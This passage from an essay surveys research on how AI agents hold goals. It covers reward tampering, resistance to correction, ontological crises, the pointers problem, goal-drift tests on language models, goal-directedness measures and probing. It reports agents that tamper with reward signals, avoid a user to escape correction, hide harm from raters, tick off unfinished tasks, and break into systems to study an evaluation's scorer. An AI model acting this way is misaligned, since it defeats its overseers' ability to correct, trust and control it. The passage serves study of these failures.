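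In one of his examples, the agent has a sensor that shows the position of something like a switch, which stays put for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. By watching the sensor, it can predict three of every four positions and guess the other, for an average score of 0.875. It can also make the sensor show any position, but then it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

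Hibbard gives two such examples and does not prove the result for agents in general. Both agents need information that a false reading would hide. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing. Faking its observations would neither help nor hurt it, so even a small side benefit could make tampering worthwhile.

The agent must also value the right part of its model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function that depends on the state of the world but gives its highest value to states in which the agent's reward is stuck at 1. A nursemaid with that utility function would model the babies and still tamper with its reward.

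### Can a reward maximiser leave its reward alone?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, as when the nursemaid rewrites the program, or it can corrupt the information the function receives, as when the nursemaid covers the camera.

An example of the first kind is an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, but the reward program's initial settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by standing on certain squares. A standard reward maximiser sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. If it brings one diamond and two rocks to the goal area, it receives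 3 points per step, although the intended program would give it −1.

One solution changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Let s be a future state of the world and θ the settings of the reward program. A standard agent adds up R(s, θ_later), the reward it will receive under the settings in place at that time. The revised agent adds up R(s, θ_now), which scores the same future state by the current settings. Changing the settings can't directly raise this score.

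Such an agent may still resist correction. If it expects its later actions to follow the new settings, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if its present settings will guide all its later actions, even though they may not. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

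Both versions still maximise a number, as a defender of reward can point out. The agent now computes that number by applying a stored standard to a predicted state of the world, instead of receiving it as a signal from outside. The model nursemaid does something close to this.

To prevent the other kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs. The reward function then has to decode those beliefs correctly. Suppose a nursemaid represents 90 per cent confidence that a baby is safe as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the same confidence might become (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updates the reward function to match, the nursemaid will start to favour danger.

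Whether an action counts as tampering depends on how we interpret the system. A robot nanny changes what its camera shows both when it turns its head and when it tapes a picture to the lens, but only the second action breaks the relation the designer intended between the camera's image and the nursery. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an ordinary mathematical description of an agent's states, actions and rewards is not enough to identify tampering with the reward function. The description must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions the designer expects it to work.

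### False beliefs

The model nursemaid can fail without tampering. Suppose baby A is in the ditch and somebody has left a doll in A's usual place. The nursemaid believes that A is safe, so it does nothing. Its goal is unmet, but it cannot tell this from its model.

Hibbard gives a more drastic example on his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, in which he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts that errors in the model cause errors in the utility function, and recommends that the agent keep improving its model as it gains experience and computing power.

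A nursemaid that could edit its own beliefs could make itself believe that every baby is safe. Whether this would help depends on how it evaluates the future. If it uses its present model, it predicts that a baby will be in the ditch and that it will falsely believe the baby is safe, so it gains nothing. If it scores each future by what it will believe at the time, the false belief scores as well as a rescue. A designer who wants the babies to be safe should therefore build a nursemaid that judges plans by its present model but lets new evidence correct that model.

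### When the concepts change

Better evidence can also change the concepts a goal depends on. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its model contains. If the agent adopts a new ontology, a goal defined in terms of the old one may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Before it can pursue the goal, it has to work out what in the new model corresponds to temperature in the old one.

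de Blanc tested a possible method on a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can tell whether it is at either end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

The method looks for a way to translate states of the new model into states of the old one, and another way to translate them back. A good pair of translations lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about movements and observations. A program starts with random translations and keeps making small changes that reduce the mismatch. The best result from ten runs was approximately this:

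| Position in the new corridor | Matching position in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to position 5, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand at the old position 3, the translation would give a utility of 1 to the new position 4 and about 0.5 to the new position 3. That is reasonable if the agent wanted to be next to the right-hand end, but not if it wanted to be two steps from the left-hand end. The old goal is consistent with both, because both descriptions referred to the same place.

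de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models. A harder case for the nursemaid would be the discovery that each robot baby consists of a body and a program, and that engineers can copy the program into another body. Suppose A's body is in the ditch and a copy of A's program is running safely in Area 1. The old concept of "baby" never had to distinguish the body from the program, so a translation that preserves predictions may not determine whether A is safe.

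A goal about observations avoids this problem, as de Blanc acknowledges. The nursemaid's possible sensor readings stay the same when its theory of babies changes, so a goal defined by those readings stays clear. He still rejects this solution because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. The designer has to choose between the risk that the agent satisfies a goal about observations by tampering with the signal and the risk that a goal about the world loses its meaning when the agent's theory changes.

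### Passing a goal to another agent

A similar problem arises when one agent tries to pursue another's goals. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that what people value depends on latent variables, parts of their model of the world that they cannot observe directly, such as another person's happiness. The pointers problem is how to direct an AI system towards what these variables stand for, when its own model may divide up the world differently.

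Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds for him to rank. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures do not show it. He would rank this world about as highly as the same world without the genocide, although he would much prefer the world without it if he knew. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a system that relied on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value and ignore suffering that they could not see.

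For example, if the nursery's administrator rated photographs taken by the nannies, the nursemaid could earn high ratings by keeping injured babies out of view behind a wall. More photographs would help only if they showed what mattered. The administrator cares about the babies themselves, including any that nobody has thought to photograph.

### What could make a goal about babies?

Philosophers have proposed several ways in which a mental state could come to refer to something. Each has different consequences for an artificial agent.

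On the causal contact view, the nursemaid's concept "baby" refers to babies because babies caused it to form. The concept can still refer to babies even if much of what the nursemaid believes about them is false. But dolls can also activate the concept. If it refers to whatever activates it, it refers to dolls too, and the nursemaid makes no mistake when it rescues a doll. A causal theory therefore needs a way to pick out the right causes, such as the babies present when the nursemaid first learned the concept. A nursemaid trained only in simulation is a difficult case because it has never had contact with a real baby.

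A description can refer to something the agent has never encountered. If "baby" means a small, wheeled robot that needs recharging, the nursemaid can make plans for babies that have not arrived yet. In Hibbard's design, the designer writes such a description, which might include a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. It may find no match or several. The parts of the description must also refer to something, so descriptions alone cannot explain all reference.

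The remaining proposal is that a state refers to what it was selected to track. If training preserved the nursemaid's concept because it helped her save babies, the concept is about babies, and responding to a doll is an error. Reward then helps determine what a goal is about, even if the agent never represents reward. But if the readings were accurate throughout training, "keep the babies safe" and "keep the reading safe" would have earned the same reward, and the selection history might favour neither interpretation. To separate them, a designer would have to include training cases in which the reading was wrong and reward the nursemaid for what happened to the baby.

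None of these theories guarantees good behaviour. A nursemaid's concept could have the function of tracking babies and still respond to every doll, just as a kitten's instinct can have the function of making it a better hunter even though the kitten chases string.

### robo-CAMAL

Davis and Gwatkin (2010), in *robo-CAMAL*, tried to connect a robot's goals to its surroundings. The robot had sonar and an omnidirectional camera, and it moved around an enclosed space containing a blue ball and other robots. Each of its goals had a success condition. The goal of hitting the ball, for example, required the robot to recognise the ball and recognise that it had hit it.

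The designers gave the robot a profile of each object, which it used to turn sensor data into beliefs such as "found(ball)". They also gave it a set of behaviours but did not tell it which ones would achieve its goals, so it had to learn associations, each combining a belief, a goal and a behaviour. Each association started with a value of 0.5. Each success moved the value a tenth of the way towards 0.95, and each failure moved it a tenth of the way towards 0.15. A new association would therefore need four successes in a row to rise above 0.65.

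Davis and Gwatkin ran 162 five-minute trials in which a robot had to find, track or hit one of three objects. They counted the associations whose values stayed above 0.65 for different lengths of time.

| Time above 0.65 | Correct associations | Incorrect associations |
|---|---|---|
| One processing cycle | 210 | 159 |
| 30 seconds | 135 | 36 |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 68 | 3 |

The robot could learn suitable behaviour, although fewer associations remained under stricter tests of success. It could also pursue one goal in several ways. For example, when it lost track of a red robot it was trying to hit, it switched to a behaviour for finding things.

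Davis and Gwatkin conclude that the robot's motivation is grounded: its goals connect to its environment through perception and action. In his thesis *Robo-CAMAL*, Gwatkin (2009) claims that the robot solves the anchoring problem, the narrower problem of creating and maintaining links between symbols and sensor data. The claim is plausible for a few known objects in a small space.

But the designers supplied the profiles, so they decided what "redrobot" should refer to. The robot also judged its success by its own beliefs, so if another object matched the profile, the robot could presumably hit that object and record a success. The trials show that the links were good enough to support learning, but not that the robot could discover and correct a faulty link.

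### Does reference explain anything?

A sceptic can argue that reference adds nothing to a full account of behaviour. Someone who knew the nursemaid's entire program and every signal it received could predict all its commands without asking what "baby" refers to. Davis and Gwatkin mention a similar argument about simple machines, such as a motor driven by a light-sensitive plate. The motor may seem to want light, but the observer may only be reading that motivation into it.

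Suppose someone replaced every baby overnight with an exact duplicate. On some causal theories, the nursemaid's goals would still be about the original babies and might now be failing, yet the nursemaid would send the same commands as before. If reference can change whether a goal is being met without changing anything the agent does, the sceptic can say that reference belongs only to our description of the machine.

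The sceptic is right that reference is not an additional cause of the nursemaid's behaviour. The program explains why the three nursemaids respond differently to a chance to cover the camera. One computes the value of a plan from predicted reward, another from a predicted reading, and the third from the predicted state of the babies. But the program contains only numbers, so describing the third calculation as a prediction about babies is already an interpretation. Without that interpretation, an observer could predict that the nursemaid would send a nanny to a doll but could not say that it had made a mistake.

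A thermostat with a faulty thermometer is mistaken only by its designer's standards, because it can do nothing about the fault. The model nursemaid can sometimes correct its mistake. If it notices that the baby in the cot has painted eyes, it revises its belief, sends a nanny to look for A and checks the cot more carefully in future. The sensor nursemaid would do none of this while its reading remained "safe". Treating the model nursemaid's goal as being about A explains all these corrections together and helps predict others not yet observed. It doesn't help with the exact duplicates, because the nursemaid could never detect the difference.

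## How agents built on language models hold goals

In the agents described so far, the designers decided where to store each goal. In an agent built on a language model, someone usually states the goal in ordinary words, and it can end up stored in several places. A separate program sends the model a text, called the context, which contains instructions and a record of the task so far. The model outputs more text, such as a command to send a nanny to Area 1. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay the same throughout a task. So what the agent finds out during the task can affect its later choices only if it is in the context or in a file that the program can add to the context.

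### Where the goal is stored

The goal can be in any of these places:

- The instructions. A developer usually writes a system prompt, which comes at the start of the context, and a user adds requests.
- A task list. Many agents divide a request into smaller tasks, write them down and tick them off.
- The surrounding program. It might keep calling the model until a test passes, for example.
- The network itself. Training gives the model tendencies, such as trying to help people, that affect what it does even when no instruction mentions them.

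Each of these can contain a goal in the narrow sense, because changing it can change what the agent tries to do. People can read a goal directly in the task list but not in the network's billions of weights.

Suppose the nursemaid is built on a language model. Its instructions in the morning are to recharge all nine babies by 6 pm and never to leave one alone beside the ditch.

| Time | What happens | What becomes of the goal |
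|---|---|---|
| 9 am | The model writes a task list with one item for each baby | The list omits the rule about the ditch, which is not a task |
| 1 pm | The context is nearly full, so the program replaces it with a summary | The summary records that six babies are done and does not mention the ditch |
| 2 pm | A nanny puts baby G down beside the ditch and goes to fetch baby H | The agent has lost the rule |
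| 4 pm | The recharge point is slow, so the model ticks off H at 50 per cent | The agent has reinterpreted "recharge" |
| 5 pm | Every item has a tick, so the program stops | A complete list has replaced nine charged babies as the test of success |

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains how an agent can lose a rule when its context is shortened. If the shortened context keeps only what the task needs, it can leave out a rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it. The program running the agent could prevent this by copying the original instructions into the context after every summary.

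The survey describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop of mistakes in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the context filling up.

Many agent programs have the model make a plan, then check whether it has met the goal before it finishes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a check may find a mistake only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. It proposes training a second model to monitor the agent and correct it as it works. The second model's task is difficult because an agent can depart from its goal through steps that each look reasonable.

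### Tests of goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four language models manage investments in a simulated firm, one quarter at a time. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so each purchase showed which one the model was following. The model also received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but none contained a direct instruction to switch.

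The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that a model put into suitable stocks fell under this pressure. A fall from 95 per cent to 40 per cent gave a score of 0.55. When the system prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the model that the stated goal was its only goal, reduced drift in every case.

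The models may have drifted more towards low emissions because training had given them a preference for protecting the environment. But Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the messages favouring low emissions were more persuasive. They also noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, as in an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. This suggests that tendencies in the network can compete with the instructions.

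In another test, the model's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it had instructions to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The danger is that the model keeps pursuing the temporary goal after that point, as in the accident Sloman described, where a means becomes an end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

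To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

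### What newer models inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Some came in both a standard version and one that reasons at length before answering. In most of the tests, the models had to keep to their goal after being given a record of earlier decisions that did not serve it.

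| Test | Which models followed the goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit | All the newer models |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and had 10 more to switch | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 |
| Continuing after the researchers rewrote the system prompt to reverse the goal | The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

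The last test shows that the record of past actions can also preserve a goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to maximise profit after the researchers removed the instruction to do so. The models were also receiving new messages in favour of profit, so the record may not have been the only reason.

A comment on the forum post *On Goal-Models* describes a kind of agent that would be prone to this problem. The agent has a model that predicts how players behave in recorded games, and it chooses each move by using the model to predict what a player who went on to win would do next. It can play quite well without a reward function, but its choices depend strongly on what it expects its future self to do. Similarly, a language model that predicts how a portfolio manager will act after 30 quarters of ignoring instructions may well predict that the manager will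 keep ignoring them. This is a plausible explanation of inherited drift, but Menon and colleagues did not test it.

Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully return to the goal under the original prompt, but consistently did so when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a separate test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and the user message right after it set low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Every model received both goals, so training must have affected which one each model pursued.

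Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, in which the model had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models recovered much better there than in the investment task, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The investment results therefore may not apply to other tasks. They also depend partly on one transcript, because every model that took over from GPT-4o mini in the 30-quarter test continued the same run.

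A low drift score is not always good. In the emergency room example, many people would want an agent to question an instruction to treat patients by insurance status. An agent with provisional commitment can drop a goal for good reason, but the score does not distinguish a justified refusal from a lapse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift, and that the proposed measures are early and not standardised.

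All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released more capable ones, so the results may not describe the agents in use in late 2026.

### Do models use all their abilities?

An agent can keep its goal and still make only a half-hearted attempt to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as:

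GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

Here R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. An agent that fully uses limited abilities scores 1, even if its result is poor.

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but a typical reading was off by nearly a tenth of the block's height. They estimated R_able by testing how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only task.

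Suppose two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the best two make one of 17. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but its towers average only 16.2, it gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of the 1.8 it could gain, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. The researchers left out models that reason at length because these often made up the simulation's replies. This omission makes the results mainly of historical interest now.

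A model may score low without lacking motivation. Combining skills may itself be a skill, and someone who can measure a block and plan a tower separately may forget to measure carefully while planning. The formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness. Still, the measure avoids the mistake of treating every failure as evidence that an agent lacks the goal.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

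In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes towards a goal square. They trained probes, which are small programs that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70 per cent of the time. Its prediction of the goal's location was off by less than two steps on average, even in 15-by-15 mazes.

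On average, 58 per cent of the moves the model got wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe decoded. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map, although some of these moves would have been right in the decoded maze by chance, because there are only four directions.

The model's activity also contained some information about its plans. A probe could predict the model's first action 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards. The map of the maze became harder to decode after the reasoning. Reasoning seems to make the network's activity encode less about the layout of the maze and more about the next step.

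However, a model can represent where the goal square is without having the goal of reaching it. The maze in the prompt already marked the goal square, so the probe may have found only the model's representation of its location.

In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing some of its internal activity with activity produced when it processed a maze with the agent or the goal somewhere else. This affected the model's choice of move only when they changed every layer at once, either where the model processed the maze or just before it answered. Changing every layer where the model processes the maze is close to giving it a different maze, so the experiment did not isolate a stored goal.

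The model also moved towards keys that it did not need to reach its goal. When a maze contained a key but no door to open, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. It may have acquired a goal from training, or only a habit of moving towards keys.

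### Can anyone locate a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and it may want to eat now or store the food for later. Researchers can rule out some of these descriptions of its goal with further experiments, but they can always think of a more specific one.

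Behaviour can also fit a goal only because the outcome is unavoidable. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route perfectly fits the goal of reaching the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a measure that accounts for an agent's abilities, such as the one Everitt and colleagues use, could in theory handle such cases.

They argue that looking inside the agent does not solve the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow.

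To support the argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups need not contain any state that represents something to achieve. The experiment also used fixed weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined activity that changed as the model worked.

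*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, is more optimistic. It proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores goal information and keeps it stable.

One test of this kind could use a maze with a key and a door. A researcher would tell the model to go to the key in some runs and to the door in others, and look for a difference in its internal activity. The researcher would then copy the "key" activity into a run with the "door" instruction. If the model went to the key, even in a new maze that required a different route, the copied state would be a goal in the narrow sense. To test whether the goal was stable, the researcher could damage that state and see whether the model restored it.

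This would not answer all of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections. A maze with two keys could show whether the model's goal was a particular key or any key, but other descriptions of the goal would remain possible, and the researcher would have to repeat the work for each network. However, an engineer who wants to stop the model from going to the key only needs to know which state sends it there, not which description of its goal is uniquely correct.

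The objection is also weaker for goals held outside the network. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, several models changed what they bought, so part of the goal was in that text. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

### Which functions do these agents have?

An agent that writes "the ditch is urgent and the recharge can wait" may be using an assessment or only producing a sentence that sounds like one. A researcher could test this by swapping the two tasks in that sentence before the next call to the model. If the agent then recharged the baby first, the sentence was helping to control its behaviour, but if it still went to the ditch, the sentence only imitated an assessment. By this standard, current agents have some but not all of the mechanisms described in earlier sections.

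| Function | Current agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generating goals | Have it for derived goals, while people and programs supply most top-level goals | Models can divide a request into tasks |
| Assessing goals | Partly have it and partly imitate it in text | A model can describe a task as important and still give it too little effort |
| Insistence | The program supplies it, if anything does | The program controls which messages reach the model and when |
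| Commitment | Have some, with support from the program | Newer models resist pressure, and programs check for completion |
| Structured content | Have it | A model can act on a new goal that includes conditions and an order in time |

The tower task provides some evidence about assessment, because the models that took too few measurements may have misjudged how much effort to put into measuring.

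Insistence is the feature these agents most clearly lack. A model usually receives every message that the program puts in its context, with no quick filter to keep out the unimportant ones. Arike and colleagues had included distracting questions from coworkers among their pressures on the agent, but Menon and colleagues left these out because they often led to long loops of replies. A model also can't detect an emergency until the program runs it. A designer could add a small, fast model that scored each new message and passed on only those above a threshold, much like Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter.

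Agents can be too committed to a goal or not committed enough. Qwen3-235B showed both failures when it kept a goal after researchers had changed its instructions and when it picked up another model's drift away from a goal. A belief-desire-intention agent has explicit conditions for dropping a goal, but a language-model agent has them only if its instructions state them, its program enforces them or training has produced something equivalent.

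There is much stronger evidence that the goals have structured content. In some tests, models were told to pursue profit until a fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. This instruction contains a condition and an order in time. Newer models consistently recognised when to switch, although some then bought the right stocks without selling the wrong ones. The models could adopt such a goal from a few sentences, which a system with a separate control loop for each goal could not do.

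Ordinary language also suits goals that are hard to score, such as building a great cathedral, an example from *On Goal-Models*.

### Deriving goals and generating them

In his essay on luccogzest, Beaudoin accepts that many AI systems can derive subgoals from a prompt, but argues that this differs from generating top-level goals. He considers the ability to generate and manage one's own top-level motives one of the most important distinctions between possible minds.

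The two processes are different, as Coddington's two rover designs showed. A language-model agent that only divides up a user's request, and so has nothing to do without one, is like the rover that recharged only to take photographs.

Generating a top-level goal does not require a sophisticated mind. A programmer could add a rule that puts "find the fire" on the agent's task list whenever a smoke detector goes off. That goal would not serve any other task, so the agent as a whole would have generated a top-level goal, even though its language model had not. Beaudoin's dividing line is more convincing if the agent must manage such goals as well as generate them. He also expects the agent to give them insistence and intensity, and to reconcile them with its other goals, standards and attitudes.

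It is harder to tell whether the model itself can generate a top-level goal. Suppose a language model controls Beaudoin's vacuuming robot and calls for help when the owner collapses. The goal of getting help could be top-level, or it could derive from a broader concern for people that the model learned in training. To tell which, researchers would have to find that concern in the network and change it, which they cannot yet do reliably.

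A very general instruction in the system prompt, such as "do whatever is best for the household", creates a similar problem, because almost any sensible goal could be a means to that end. A researcher could remove the instruction and see whether the model still calls for help. If it does, the goal did not depend on that instruction.

The same uncertainty arises in real incidents. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked. Understanding the scorer could have been a means of scoring well.

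Derived goals can also turn into top-level ones. When a model in the investment tests kept pursuing profit after the temporary phase had ended, profit no longer served any goal in its instructions. The model may have adopted profit as an end in itself, or it may only have been repeating its earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues combined the temporary goal with pressure to keep it, then asked GPT-4o mini what its goal was. In a large majority of runs, its answer departed from its original goal. This supports the first explanation, but the same tendency to copy earlier text could also have produced these answers.

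Beaudoin also argues that remembering a user does not make a system attached to that user, because an attachment changes which goals arise and how insistent they are. This contrast is less sharp for an agent built on a language model, because a stored fact can also change which goals arise. If the household robot's memory file says that its owner has diabetes, and the program adds the file to every context, the robot might form the goal of offering food whenever the owner looks unsteady. Deleting that line from the file would end the change at once, whereas a bereaved person's attachment can keep producing goals for months.
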